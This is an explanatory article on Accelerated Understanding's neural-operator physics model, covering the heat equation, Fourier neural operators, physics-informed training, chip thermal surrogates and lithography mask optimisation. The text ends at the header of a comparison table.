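# What Accelerated Understanding's physics model is meant to be used for

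## What the company announced and how its model predicts physics

Accelerated Understanding is a San Francisco company that develops an AI model for simulating physical systems, such as heat in a computer chip or air moving around the planet. Its founders are Anima Anandkumar, a professor of computing and mathematical sciences at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), and her husband Benedikt Jenik, an engineer who builds computing infrastructure for AI. Business Standard's *Anima Anandkumar bets on physical AI to solve science's hardest problems* (2026) reports that they started the company in early 2024. They worked out of public view until they unveiled the model on 25 August 2026. The model predicts how quantities like temperature, pressure and velocity change in space and time, whereas a language model such as ChatGPT predicts the next word of a text. The company wants engineers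 to use it where they now run slow simulations or build prototypes.

The model is based on neural operators, a type of neural network for physics that predates the company. Anandkumar helped pioneer them from 2020 on, while she worked at Caltech and at the chip designer Nvidia. Her groups built separate neural operators for weather forecasting, fusion research and several other jobs. The company is betting that one much larger model can do all of these jobs and more.

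### The launch and the uses the founders have named

Dastin broke the news for Reuters on the day of the launch in *The AI founders who walked away from Bezos-backed Prometheus*. In tests, the model handled 5 trillion pieces of data in a single query, about 5 million times what Anthropic's and Google's flagship language models usually accept. The leading example of a use was chip design, where the founders argue that a model with a grasp of physics can help engineers choose materials and control temperatures with less trial and error in the lab. They also think the same model can power robots, predict extreme weather and sift geological data for energy companies. Dastin gives no test results for any of these uses, so they were still intentions at the launch.

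The company is looking for deals with other businesses before it offers anything to consumers. Anandkumar would not name the computing providers that supply its hardware. After a dinner in late 2024, the investor Vik Bajaj offered the couple a stake of up to 35% in Project Prometheus, the industrial AI company he later founded with Jeff Bezos, but they kept building their own company.

Soon after the launch, the founders discussed their priorities on Latent Space, a podcast for AI engineers. They plan to pursue the semiconductor and energy markets first, according to Summify's *Faster Chips Designs That Don't Melt*, an automatic summary of the interview. The semiconductor work covers chip design and production. The energy work ranges from designing energy systems to finding geothermal heat and critical minerals. The founders also mentioned aerospace, mainly as one of the fields they chose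 for training, because they wanted to see whether training a single model on one kind of physics would improve its results on very different kinds.

Medical devices belong less clearly on the list. In October 2026 Anandkumar told Business Standard about a catheter whose inner shape her team had improved by simulation, and the same article credits "her AI model" with winning over weather agencies. Both achievements came from earlier neural operators. Slides that Anandkumar (2024) prepared for a US government advisory committee in February 2024, two and a half years before the launch, already show the catheter and a weather model in service at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Kumar (2026), in *Caltech’s Anima Anandkumar figures in TIME 100 AI list*, distinguishes her earlier work from the company more carefully. He quotes *TIME* on what her algorithms have done for weather,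 fusion, quantum computers and chip manufacturing, and describes the company as an attempt to scale such methods up into a universal model.

### Heat in a block, and how a solver computes it

Consider a block of silicon one centimetre on each side, with a hot spot in one corner. An engineer wants to know how warm every part of the block will be one second from now. Write u(x, y, z, t) for the temperature at the position x, y, z and the time t. Heat flows from hot to cold, so a point warms up when its immediate surroundings are hotter than it is on average, and cools when they are colder. The heat equation puts this into symbols:

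∂u/∂t = α (∂²u/∂x² + ∂²u/∂y² + ∂²u/∂z²)

The left side is the rate at which the temperature at one point changes. The bracket on the right measures how much hotter or colder the immediate surroundings are than that point. The constant α, the thermal diffusivity, measures how readily a material evens out differences in temperature. For silicon at room temperature, it is about 0.88 square centimetres per second. An equation like this, which relates how a quantity changes across space and time, is a partial differential equation (PDE). Other PDEs describe flowing water, electromagnetic fields and bending metal, and many of them are much harder to solve than this one.

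The equation determines only what happens at each point in the next instant. Predicting the state of the whole block one second later requires solving the equation. Mathematicians can write a formula for the answer in a few simple cases. For a real chip, with many layers of material and heat sources that switch on and off, engineers use a numerical solver, a program that approximates the answer on a grid.

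Suppose the solver places 100 points along each edge of the block. That makes a million points, each a distance h of about 0.1 millimetres from the next, and the solver stores one temperature for each. It then moves forward in short time steps of length Δt. In every step it gives each point a new temperature:

new u = u + (α Δt / h²) × (sum of the six neighbours − 6u)

Suppose the factor α Δt / h² is 0.1 and a point is at 80 degrees, with five neighbours at 80 and the sixth at 60. The neighbours' temperatures add up to 460, and six times the point's temperature is 480, so the difference is −20. Multiplying this by the factor gives −2, so the point cools to 78 degrees. The solver does the same for all the other points and then begins the next step.

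Doubling the resolution in all three dimensions and in time multiplies the work by 16, because the block has eight times as many points and the simulation takes twice as many steps. The work grows even faster with the simple scheme described here, which is stable only if Δt stays below h²/(6α). Above that limit, errors grow from step to step until the results are meaningless. Halving h therefore cuts the longest safe time step to a quarter, and the work grows 32-fold. Simulating one second of heat flow in the silicon block takes about 53,000 steps and 53 billion point updates with 100 points per edge, and 1.7 trillion updates with 200. Better solvers can take longer steps, though each step requires more arithmetic, and the factor of 16 is a fair rule of thumb for them.

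A modern processor works through even the larger of these counts quickly. But a chip's smallest features measure tens of nanometres or less. A uniform grid with a point every 10 nanometres would need a million points along each edge of the block, or 10¹⁸ in all, and no computer can hold that many in memory. Engineers therefore use uneven meshes and simplified models of the small parts. The solver also keeps nothing from one run to the next. If a designer moves the hot spot by a millimetre, the program repeats the whole calculation, so testing a thousand candidate layouts takes a thousand runs.

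### From a solver to a neural operator

An ordinary neural network turns one fixed-length list of numbers into another, for example an image of 64 by 64 pixels into a label. The temperature of the silicon block is instead a function, with a value at every point of the block, and any grid only samples it. Mathematicians call a rule that turns one function into another an operator. The rule that turns the starting temperature field into the field one second later is an example. A neural operator is a network that learns such a rule from examples. In Caltech's *Extending AI Architectures to Address Continuous Scientific Problems*, Anandkumar argues that continuous functions describe physical systems such as the atmosphere, so a model meant to understand those systems should learn the functions themselves.

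A neural operator can therefore train on one grid and make predictions on another, according to the university's research page, AI4Science @ Caltech. The number of parameters (the adjustable numbers a network learns) also does not depend on the resolution, according to Kossaifi's lecture slides. A finer grid needs more memory and computing time, but it does not need a bigger network.

Accelerated Understanding has not published the exact architecture of its model. Dastin reports that it does not use the Transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, and relies instead on neural operators, a class that includes many designs. The best known is the Fourier neural operator, which illustrates the principle well, though the August 2026 model may add to it or change it.

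For the silicon block, it starts at each grid point with the few numbers known there, such as the starting temperature and the material's properties. A small network turns them into a longer list of perhaps 64 numbers, written v(x), where x now stands for the position in the block. Each entry in the list forms a field across the whole block, called a channel.

Then come several Fourier layers, commonly four. Each one takes in v and produces a new list v′ at every point:

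v′(x) = s(W v(x) + F⁻¹(R F v)(x))

The formula first applies F, the Fourier transform, which rewrites each channel as a sum of waves, from broad waves that span the whole block to fine ripples. The result, F v, lists the strength of each wave. The layer keeps only the broader waves and sets the fine ones to zero. R contains one matrix of learned weights for each wave the layer keeps, and multiplying by R strengthens or weakens a wave and mixes its channels. F⁻¹, the inverse Fourier transform, then adds the altered waves together into a field over the block.

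W is another learned matrix. It acts on v(x) at each point separately, so it preserves local detail that would otherwise be lost with the fine waves. The layer then passes each number through s, a simple fixed function such as one that replaces every negative number with zero. After the final layer, a second small network turns the 64 numbers at each point back into one, the predicted temperature.

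Waves are ideal for describing heat, even in a hot spot. In a uniform block, if we assume for simplicity that heat leaving through one face comes back in through the opposite one, the heat equation never mixes one wave with another. It shrinks each by the factor exp(−α|k|²t), where t is the elapsed time and |k| is 2π divided by the wavelength. In silicon, a ripple one centimetre long fades to 37% of its height in about 29 milliseconds, and a ripple half as long does so in about 7. One Fourier layer can reproduce this exactly for every wave it keeps if R is set to these factors, W is set to zero, and s leaves the numbers unchanged. This replaces the solver's 53,000 steps with one multiplication per wave.

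In most problems, the waves affect one another. For example, large eddies in a turbulent fluid break up into small ones, and the material in a chip changes from layer to layer. The function s and the network's multiple layers account for these interactions. Passing a wave through s creates new waves at other frequencies, which the next layer's R then weights. No formula gives the right weights for these problems, so the network has to learn them from examples. Its answer is an approximation, and somebody must check how accurate it is.

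The formula also explains why the model isn't tied to any one grid. The weights in R apply to waves, and a wave one centimetre long is the same wave whether it is sampled at 64 points or 256. Anandkumar's slides show an earlier neural operator that trained on grids of 64 by 64 points and predicted on grids of 256 by 256. However, a model that can run on a finer grid won't necessarily be accurate there. If the training examples are too coarse to contain small eddies, the network can't learn from them how small eddies behave. The earlier operator also used the governing equation, which supplies some of the information missing from the coarse examples.

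The fast Fourier transform also needs evenly spaced points, but a catheter or an aircraft wing does not fit neatly on an even grid. Later designs in the family therefore transfer values from an irregular mesh to a regular grid first, and back again at the end.

The strongest argument for replacing the Transformer is the amount of computation it requires. Its central operation, attention, compares every item in the input with every other, so n items require about n² comparisons. The fast Fourier transform also lets every point influence every other, but takes only about n log n operations. For a million points, that is roughly 20 million operations instead of a trillion. For a trillion points, it is about 4 × 10¹³ instead of 10²⁴.

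Industrial problems do reach such sizes. A simulation with 600 points in each of the three dimensions of space and in time already has 130 billion points. In Latent Space's *We have foundation models for language, not for physics*, an earlier interview with Anandkumar alone, she puts industrial work at hundreds of billions to a trillion points and concludes that for a Transformer "all of the world's compute will not be enough". By a rough calculation, standard attention over a trillion points with 1,000 channels takes about 4 × 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. A million chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would need about 46 days to compute a single layer of a single prediction. Her remark would be an exaggeration about a single prediction, but it is fair if she means training, which requires a great many.

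Her comparison uses standard attention, but engineers have variants that need less computation. Video models, for instance, commonly merge neighbouring pixels into patches, which makes n much smaller. Losing detail can matter more in physics than in a film. According to Summify, the August 2026 model takes in its four-dimensional data without this compression.

Several of the intended uses also depend on calculating how a neural operator's predicted output would change if any part of the input changed slightly. A computer can do this for all parts of the input at once. A designer who wants a cooler chip can then move each component a little in the direction that lowers the temperature, and repeat. Engineers call this inverse design, because it works back from a wanted behaviour to the layout that produces it. Anandkumar says earlier neural operators did this for catheters and for lithography,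 the printing of circuits on silicon.

### The size of a 5-trillion-point query

One way to reach the launch figure of 5 trillion is to model a fluid on a grid of 1,000 points in each of the three directions of space, over 1,000 moments in time. That gives 1,000⁴, or a trillion, combinations of place and moment. If the model handles five physical quantities at each (temperature, pressure, and velocity in three directions), the total is 5 trillion numbers. The company has not explained how its own test reached that total.

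At two bytes per number, 5 trillion numbers take up 10 terabytes. The best Nvidia chips of 2025 have 288 gigabytes of memory each, so the data alone would fill 35 of them. With 64 channels at each of the trillion points, the values in one layer of the network take up 128 terabytes, the memory of about 445 chips. According to Summify, the founders told Latent Space that a single data sample can be too large for a whole server, and that they had to devise a new way to split samples across many machines. A Fourier transform uses every part of the field, so machines that each hold one slice have to exchange large amounts of data in every layer. Jenik's background in infrastructure looks as relevant to this problem as Anandkumar's in mathematics.

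The comparison with language models, 5 million times the input, treats one number in a physical field as equivalent to one token, which is a word or piece of a word. But neighbouring temperatures in a block of silicon are nearly equal, so most of them add little information, while words in a contract are much harder to predict from their neighbours. The ratio is a fair measure of the engineering feat, but not of how accurate the model's predictions are or how hard a problem it can solve.

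Summify gives the model's context, the amount of data it handles at once, as a trillion for training and 5 trillion for inference, the use of the finished model. The training context is normally smaller because training has to keep many intermediate results in memory that a finished model can discard. The largest query was therefore bigger than any input the model had trained on, and the quality of its result depends on how well a neural operator works on larger inputs. The difference in resolution may be modest, since five times as many points, if all were used for finer detail, would make a four-dimensional grid only about 1.5 times finer in each dimension. The earlier model on the 2024 slides went to grids four times finer than in training, though on two-dimensional problems. The founders reserve the full 5 trillion for the most complex problems and expect users to explore designs at lower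 resolution.

The network has grown a great deal. In February 2024, around the time the company started, Anandkumar's slides described a plan for a "PDE foundation model" that would train on data from many equations and then adapt to particular tasks. In March 2025, she told Shaastra, a science magazine of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, about a model that solved several kinds of PDE, including those for fluid flow and heat transfer. It had roughly as many parameters as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, whose largest version had 1.5 billion. The founders now talk about training a model with up to a trillion parameters.

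The parameter count by itself is a poor guide to how much physics the model has learned, and a trillion parameters in a neural operator may not be comparable to a trillion in a language model. For example, a Fourier layer in four dimensions with 256 channels that keeps 32 waves in each dimension has about a million combinations of waves. Each combination needs a 256-by-256 matrix of complex weights, and a computer stores each complex weight as two ordinary numbers. One layer then has about 137 billion parameters, and eight layers have more than a trillion. Researchers have ways to compress these matrices, and the company may well use a different kind of layer.

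### How the company trains the model

Language models learn from text that people had already written. Physics has no comparable supply of data, and Latent Space puts the open datasets in many areas of physics at tens or hundreds of thousands of examples. Accelerated Understanding therefore generates its own data by running numerical solvers. For the silicon block, a solver would compute the temperature one second later for thousands of different hot spots and materials. The network makes a prediction from each starting temperature field, and training adjusts its weights to reduce the difference between that prediction and the solver's answer.

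This approach has two drawbacks. Each training example requires a full run of the solver, so the method is worthwhile only if the finished model is used for many more predictions than there were training examples. The network also learns to reproduce the solver's errors. If a coarse grid smears out a hot spot in the solver's results, the network will smear it out as well.

The founders' remedy is to use the equation itself as a second teacher. For heat, subtract the right-hand side of the equation from the left:

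r = ∂u/∂t − α (∂²u/∂x² + ∂²u/∂y² + ∂²u/∂z²)

This quantity r is the PDE residual, the amount by which a prediction fails to satisfy the governing equation. For an exact solution it is zero everywhere. Suppose the network predicts that a certain point warms by 3 degrees per second, but the equation, applied to the temperatures predicted around that point, gives only 2. The residual there is 1 degree per second, and training can reduce this error without a solver's answer to compare with. Usually, the training program averages r² over all points, multiplies the average by a chosen weight, adds the result to the error against the solver data, and adjusts the network to reduce the sum.

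According to Summify, the founders see two advantages in this. The first is that the training signal is dense. When a person rates a chatbot's answer, the model gets a single judgement on the whole text, whereas the residual has a value at every point of the predicted field. The second is that the model can become better than its training data. This is plausible, because the program can evaluate the residual on a finer grid than the solver used, where the solver's own errors show up. The evidence that the August 2026 model does this is the founders' own statement. Summify uses the term physics-informed neural networks, which strictly means networks that each learn the solution of a single problem. A model for many problems is closer to the physics-informed neural operator on the 2024 slides.

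A prediction can have a small residual and still be wrong. A block at a constant 20 degrees throughout satisfies the heat equation perfectly, but it is the wrong answer for a block with a hot spot in the corner. Training must therefore also hold the prediction to the right starting temperatures and the conditions at the block's faces. The method also needs a known equation with known constants. These exist for heat in pure silicon, but nobody has directly measured the properties of rock two kilometres underground, so training there can only fit the prediction to an equation based on an engineer's best guess.

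Generating its own training data also lets Accelerated Understanding choose the order in which the model sees it, whereas text from the internet mixes all levels of difficulty. The company can start with simpler equations at low resolution and work up to harder ones in finer detail. This works well with a neural operator because the weights it learns on a coarse grid still work on a fine one. An example with 125 points in each of the four dimensions is 4,096 times smaller than one with 1,000, and the network can learn a good deal of basic physics from these smaller examples before it trains on full-size ones.

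## Chip design: heat, materials and layout

Chip design is the founders' leading commercial use for the August 2026 model, and much of that work concerns heat. Anandkumar told Business Standard that as chip makers pack more transistors into less space, the question is how to lay them out to "make sure the physics does not come in the way". Dastin describes the AI that various companies already use for semiconductor work as writing programs and reasoning through text, whereas Accelerated Understanding wants to predict temperatures directly.

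Summify mentions a more specific aim, designing a chip's digital and analog parts together. A digital circuit only has to distinguish a high voltage from a low one, but an analog circuit, such as a radio receiver, works with exact voltages. The voltage across a silicon junction falls by about 2 millivolts for each degree of warming, so if a busy processor warms one of two matched transistors more than the other, they no longer match. An engineer who saw the temperature map early would put the analog part somewhere else.

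### Temperature drops through a stack of layers

To predict a chip's temperatures, an engineer needs a power map, which gives the heat that each part of the chip produces. The other inputs are the thickness and thermal conductivity of every layer and the strength of the cooling at the surface. The output is the temperature at every point. Once the chip has run long enough for its temperatures to settle, they obey a simpler form of the heat equation:

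∇·(k∇T) + Q = 0

Here T is the temperature, k is the conductivity of the material at each point, and Q is the heat produced there per unit of volume. The equation requires every small piece of the chip to pass on exactly as much heat as it receives and produces.

If heat flows straight through a flat layer, the equation reduces to simple arithmetic:

temperature drop = heat flux × thickness / conductivity

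The choice of materials strongly affects how hot a chip gets. Silicon conducts about 150 watts per metre per degree (W/mK). At a heat flux of 100 watts per square centimetre, or a million watts per square metre, the temperature drops by 1,000,000 × 0.0001 / 150, or about 0.7 degrees, across a layer of silicon 100 micrometres thick. Silicon dioxide, the glassy insulator in chips, conducts only about 1.4 W/mK, so the drop across a layer 20 micrometres thick is about 14 degrees. An insulator with a conductivity of 10 W/mK would reduce that drop to 2 degrees.

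Real heat also spreads sideways, so two busy processor cores warm each other if they sit side by side. Moving them apart can lower the peak temperature without changing the total power. But it lengthens the wires between them, so the coolest layout is rarely the best one overall.

Stacking chips makes the problem much harder. Suppose a stack has four chips, each producing 50 watts per square centimetre, with the cooler on top and 20 micrometres of material as resistive as oxide in each joint. The lowest joint carries the heat of one chip, and the temperature drops by about 7 degrees across it. The next two joints carry the heat of two and three chips, so the drops are 14 and 21 degrees. The bottom chip therefore runs about 43 degrees hotter than the top one. For n chips, the difference is about 7 × n(n − 1)/2 degrees, so in a stack of eight it would reach 200 degrees, which no ordinary chip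 could survive. Manufacturers therefore need better joints or chips that produce less heat, such as memory.

The joints and layers aren't uniform either. Copper pillars called through-silicon vias, each in a thin sleeve of oxide, carry signals up and down the stack. A solver needs a very fine mesh to represent thousands of them, so engineers often replace the whole array with a uniform layer that has the same average behaviour. *Therm-FM* (Huang, Xin and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for this layer's conductivity. If the layer is 5% copper, 2% oxide and 93% silicon, its conductivity is about 160 W/mK vertically but only about 132 W/mK sideways, because the oxide sleeves keep sideways heat out of the copper. The formulas assume a regular array and don't give the temperature right beside a single via.

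### How heat affects current and mechanical stress

The power map depends on temperature. Transistors leak some current even when they are off, and the leakage grows as they warm up. Suppose each watt warms a processor by 0.5 degrees and each degree adds 0.4 watts of leakage. At 100 watts the processor warms by 50 degrees, which adds 20 watts, which adds 10 degrees, and so on until the total rise is 62.5 degrees. If each degree added 2 watts or more, the temperature would keep climbing. Heat also slows signals in the wiring because the resistance of copper rises by about 0.4% per degree, so a wire 25 degrees hotter has about 10% more resistance.

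Copper also expands several times as much as silicon when heated. If a chip warms by 80 degrees and the silicon keeps a copper via from expanding, the stress is roughly 130 megapascals by a simple one-dimensional estimate. Soft copper starts to deform permanently well below that. Stress in the silicon around the via also changes how easily electrons move through nearby transistors, which affects how fast the transistors switch.

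A full prediction therefore has to solve for heat, current and stress together, which engineers call multiphysics simulation. Design software suppliers are moving toward this approach with conventional solvers. Johnston (2026) reports in a sponsored article, *Multiphysics moves to the heart of semiconductor design*, that Synopsys has combined Ansys's simulation technology with its own chip-design tools.

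### How designers deal with heat today

Engineers mostly compute chip temperatures with the finite-element method, which divides a package into many small pieces and solves the heat equation approximately across them. Common tools include Ansys Icepak, Cadence Celsius and COMSOL. A full simulation of a complex package takes minutes to hours, according to *A Composable AI-Accelerated Iterative Solver for 3D-IC Thermal Modeling* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). That is acceptable for a final check but far too slow for comparing hundreds of layouts.

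Most circuit designers never run such a simulation. They work from a process design kit, a set of files in which the manufacturer describes how its transistors behave and how designers may lay them out. Temperature is a setting in these files. Designers typically check that a circuit works at a few extremes, such as −40 and 125 °C, and add a safety margin. If the hottest spot never exceeds 95 °C, the chip is slower or larger than it had to be.

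Teams have to choose these margins early, before they have a layout to compute a temperature map from. The detailed thermal simulation comes near the end, when moving one block means redoing the wiring and timing checks around it. According to Summify, the founders want to gain performance in designs that the traditional order of work holds back, which fits this problem well.

A surrogate, a fast learned model that stands in for a solver, could provide the temperature map at the start of the design process. Li and colleagues' solver takes 146 seconds for one package, so a thousand candidate layouts would take about 41 hours. Their surrogate takes 0.82 seconds per package, so the same thousand would take about 14 minutes. An engineer could then choose the layout and the margins together, and run the solver on the few best candidates. Vinci, a competitor of Accelerated Understanding, also offers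 physics AI for comparing designs early, according to Gayton (2026) in *Physics AI accelerates chip design with Vinci*.

The gain in performance also depends on the manufacturer. A designer can see from a good temperature map that a margin is too generous, but the manufacturer decides the conditions under which it will guarantee its transistors. Better layouts are easier to obtain, because a designer can adopt them without anyone's permission.

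### What published surrogates have achieved

Several research groups have built surrogates for chip temperature, some of them with engineers from Cadence, which sells Celsius. *DeepOHeat* (Liu, Li and colleagues) trained an early neural operator for this task using the PDE residual alone, without solver data. *DeepOHeat-v1* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) improved the operator and used it to search for cooler layouts. Li and colleagues cover packages in which processors and memory stacks share a silicon base. *ThermLeT* (Parekh, Devulapally and colleagues, 2026) used a Transformer instead for packages of this kind.

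| Work | Test problem | Error against the reference | Reference solver | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | One block of uniform material under varying cooling | Within 0.1 °C at the hottest and coldest points | Celsius 3D | 1,200 on a CPU, 120,000 on a GPU |
| Yu and colleagues | Three layers with ten heat sources | About 0.1 °C on average | Finite-difference solver | 70 for a whole layout search |
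| Li and colleagues | 1 to 3 processors and 1 to 10 memory stacks on a 5 mm base | 0.25 °C on average | Celsius | 178 |
| Parekh and colleagues | Layouts derived from three chip architectures | 2.24 °C on average | Finite-element solvers such as Ansys | About 10,000 |

The speed-ups are not comparable. Liu and colleagues ran Celsius on an ordinary processor but ran their network on a graphics chip, which accounts for a factor of 100 in their larger figure. Parekh and colleagues' model is about 10,000 times faster than a finite-element solver but only about 11 times faster than HotSpot, a simplified thermal simulator that many researchers use. It is still an advance over HotSpot because it is also much more accurate.

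The 70-fold figure is the most informative because it covers a complete design task. Yu and colleagues' program moved the ten heat sources in 1,000 steps, looking for the layout with the lowest peak temperature. With the solver at every step, the search took 4.94 hours and reached a peak of 54.0 °C. With the neural operator alone, it took 3 minutes, but the layout it found peaked at 55.4 °C. When the program also checked every prediction against the heat equation and passed the doubtful ones to a solver as starting guesses, the search took about 4 minutes and reached 54.2 °C.

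The solver was needed for 299 of the 1,000 layouts. Many of these had high-power components close together, where an engineer most needs a reliable answer.

The check is crude. It can flag suspicious predictions, but it doesn't measure how many degrees they are off. A prediction passed if its residual was less than nine times as large as the known terms in the equation, such as the heat sources. This threshold is less loose than it looks, because the residual greatly exaggerates fine ripples. On this chip's grid, with points 0.01 millimetres apart, an error that alternates between a hundredth of a degree too warm and a hundredth too cool produces a residual as large as the strongest heat source. A prediction that is one degree too warm everywhere adds to the residual only at the cooled surfaces.

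Li and colleagues give the clearest warning about new designs. They trained a network on whole packages that always had two processors and eight memory stacks. On new packages with the same counts, its average error was 0.43 degrees. When the counts changed, the error rose to 26 degrees. In one example, the network still predicted the hot spots in the right places but overestimated the temperature of the whole package by about 24 degrees.

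To fix this, the researchers trained a separate neural operator for each type of component. Each one predicts the temperature and heat flow at its own edges, passes them to its neighbours, and repeats the calculation with their predictions, usually about five times. Under the same change in numbers, this version's error rose only from 0.28 to 0.35 degrees. When the researchers reused its model of the silicon base in a different kind of package without retraining, the average error rose to about 1 degree, and in one example it missed a sharp temperature jump at the edge of a component.

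The August 2026 model, which takes in a whole problem at once, is more like the network that failed. But that network was trained on 4,000 examples of a single configuration, and a model trained on many kinds of package may do much better. Varying the number of chips would be a simple way to test this.

Training data is the other obstacle. At 146 seconds per run, the 5,000 examples for the whole-package network require more than eight days of solver time. Huang and colleagues tried to avoid generating so much data by starting from Poseidon, a network already trained on the equations of fluid flow. Friction spreads momentum through a fluid much as heat spreads through a solid, so part of what Poseidon had learned also applied to heat. On several measures, their model needed only 10 to 30 examples of a new chip to match or beat networks trained on the full data.

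This is encouraging for the founders, whose whole plan relies on training in one field helping in another. But Huang and colleagues' model still needed fresh examples for each new chip. The materials were also fixed within each test, so it could not be used to compare one insulator with another. Its core uses a type of Transformer, the design that Accelerated Understanding has abandoned.

Chips are difficult for the Fourier neural operator in particular because it discards the high-frequency components needed to represent the sharp edges of hot spots. *Self-Attention to Operator Learning-based 3D-IC Thermal Simulation* describes this loss of detail and adds two other kinds of network to restore it, one of them based on attention. The combined model is 842 times faster than finite-element methods. If the August 2026 model uses Fourier layers, it will also need a way to deal with this loss.

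### From test chips to the August 2026 model

These results make the company's chip plans believable. Neural operators can predict chip temperatures to within a degree and find a good layout in minutes, at least when trained for that job. Accelerated Understanding has published no comparable figures for its own model, so nobody outside the company and its customers can tell whether its general model does as well as these specialised ones.

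The published test chips are also small and simple. Liu and colleagues gave their block a thermal conductivity of 0.1 W/mK, about 1/1,500 of silicon's. Yu and colleagues' chip is 1 millimetre wide and is modelled with about 570,000 grid points. A typical package in Li and colleagues' tests has two processors and eight memory stacks, represented by about 80,000 temperatures. A single graphics chip can handle problems of this size, and early layout work may not involve much larger ones.

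The 5-trillion-point capacity would allow more detail. Spread over a package 30 millimetres square and 1 millimetre thick, 5 trillion points would lie about 0.6 micrometres apart. That spacing is fine enough to represent individual vias several micrometres wide, where engineers now use averages, but much too coarse for individual transistors. This would be a real advance over the published surrogates if the company could obtain training examples with that much detail.

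The four surrogates in the table predict only the temperature from a given power map, so none of them models the feedback between heat, current and stress. A model that handled all three together would be far more useful to a chip designer than another fast heat solver. A model trained on many kinds of physics seems a natural candidate, but this has not yet been demonstrated.

The promise of less trial and error in the lab also holds only in part. Once engineers know a material's conductivity, a surrogate can predict how it will perform in thousands of layouts, so they need fewer prototypes. But someone still has to determine the conductivity, which can change with thickness. A silicon film 20 nanometres thick conducts heat only about a seventh as well as a thick piece. The errors in the table are also differences from a solver's answer, not from the temperature of a real chip.

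*OpenTherm* (2026) offers a common benchmark for temperature prediction in stacked and side-by-side chips. The company could run the August 2026 model on it for a direct comparison without revealing any customer's design.

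## Chip manufacture: printing circuits on silicon

The founders' semiconductor plans also cover making the chips, though Summify doesn't specify a step. Anandkumar has previously worked on lithography, the step that uses light to print a circuit's pattern on silicon. In 2022, while at Nvidia, she and seven colleagues trained a neural operator to design lithography masks. *TIME* was almost certainly referring to this work when it credited her algorithms with optimising "a key step in computer chip manufacturing", in a passage that Business Standard quotes.

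### Why the printed shape differs from the drawn one

A factory builds a chip layer by layer on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. For each patterned layer, it coats the wafer with resist, a material that changes chemically where light hits it. A lithography machine shines light through a mask, a plate that carries the layer's pattern, and a lens projects a reduced image onto the resist. A liquid then washes away the resist that the light hit, and the factory etches the silicon or other material beneath the gaps.

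*The Lithography Handbook* (Aslanyan, 2026) describes the patterns as smaller than a virus. Many machines print lines about 40 nanometres wide using ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. The most advanced use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, with mirrors instead of lenses. Light spreads out, or diffracts, when it passes through a very small opening. Light from finer details on the mask leaves at wider angles, and light from the finest details misses the lens altogether. Corners therefore come out rounded and lines too short, and light from one shape spills onto its neighbours.

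Anandkumar, in *AI Accelerating Science*, a set of slides for a 2023 chip-design symposium, splits the prediction of the printed shape into an optical step and a resist step. The optical step computes the light intensity I at every point of the wafer from the mask M, which is 1 where light passes and 0 where it does not. A common approximation is:

I = Σₖ αₖ |hₖ ⊗ M|²

The symbol ⊗ stands for convolution, which replaces the value at each point with a weighted sum of the values around it. Each hₖ is a set of weights describing part of the blur from the light source and lens, and αₖ is the importance of that part. Squaring converts the strength of the light wave into intensity. In the simplest resist model, the pattern prints wherever I exceeds a fixed threshold.

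In a simplified example, the lens applies a single blur, a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30 nanometres, and the resist responds at 30% of full intensity. A long line 60 nanometres wide on the mask (measured at wafer scale) prints only about 47 nanometres wide. A square hole 60 nanometres across does not print at all, because the light at its centre reaches only 22% of full intensity. The engineer has to draw a hole about 85 nanometres across to print one that is 60 nanometres across.

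### The forward and inverse tasks

A chip maker has to predict the pattern a mask will print, which is the forward task, and also find a mask that prints the wanted pattern, which is the inverse task. No simple formula gives this mask, because changing one shape alters the light on its neighbours, so their corrections have to change too.

The usual method, optical proximity correction, shifts the edges of the shapes on the mask, simulates the print, and repeats until the errors are small. Inverse lithography is more thorough and treats every pixel of the mask as adjustable. A program simulates the print and adds up the squared differences from the wanted pattern. It then calculates how that total would change if each pixel let through slightly more or less light, and adjusts all the pixels to reduce the total. The resist's sharp threshold would make most of these changes zero, so the program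 replaces it with a steep but smooth curve.

This is basic inverse design, and the masks it produces often look nothing like the circuit. They have wavy outlines and small extra bars that are too thin to print but improve the light on nearby shapes. The search can settle on a mediocre mask that no small change improves. Yang and Ren note in *ILILT* that conventional inverse-lithography programs therefore depend heavily on a good starting mask.

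The search takes a lot of computation. At one pixel per nanometre, a tile 2 micrometres square has 4 million pixels, and every round simulates all of them. A square centimetre of chip contains 25 million such tiles, and a modern chip needs dozens of masks. Anandkumar says in her slides that one design takes days on hundreds or thousands of computer clusters. A typical set of masks takes at least 30 million hours of processor time, according to ICTbusiness' *AMD Achieves First TSMC N2 Product Silicon Milestone*. That is 12.5 days on 100,000 processors.

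### A neural operator that designs masks

*Large Scale Mask Optimization Via Convolutional Fourier Neural Operator* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2022) trains a network to produce a mask from the wanted pattern in a single pass, without the search. A Fourier neural operator suits the job because its layers resemble the optics. Applying its learned weights to the waves amounts to a convolution, like the blur in the formula above, and both the layer and the lens discard fine waves.

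The standard design transforms the whole layout at once, which the researchers found too computationally demanding for large layouts. Their version, the convolutional Fourier neural operator, cuts the layout into square patches and applies the same small Fourier operator to each. A second step mixes each patch with its neighbours so that information can cross the borders. The network does this in three parallel branches with different patch sizes. A fourth branch uses ordinary convolution layers to restore the fine detail that the Fourier layers discard, because changing a few pixels on the mask can greatly alter the print. The last layers merge the four branches into one mask.

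The training set had 1,000 tiles of metal wiring and 2,784 tiles of vias, the vertical connections between wiring layers. Each tile was 2 micrometres square. A conventional optimiser supplied a mask for each tile, but its search often gets stuck, so these masks were probably not the best possible.

The researchers dealt with this by letting the network improve its own training data. After initial training, the network designed a new mask for every training tile. A lithography simulator predicted the print from this mask and from the optimiser's mask. If the network's mask gave the smaller error, it became the new target. The team then trained the network on the improved set and repeated the process, for five rounds in all. The first round replaced 51% of the via masks and 11% of the metal masks. After five rounds, the totals were 74% and 27%.

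The loop works because the simulator only has to determine which of two masks is better, so nobody needs to know the best possible mask. One simulation also takes far less computation than a full search. A conventional optimiser can't benefit in the same way, since it carries nothing over from one layout to the next.

The team tested the network on ten metal and ten via layouts, each 6 micrometres square, nine times as large as a training tile. They compared it with the optimiser that supplied the original masks and with A2-ILT, a newer program that uses reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) to guide a conventional search. Both of these programs ran on graphics chips.

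| Average per layout | Original optimiser | A2-ILT | Neural operator |
|---|---|---|---|
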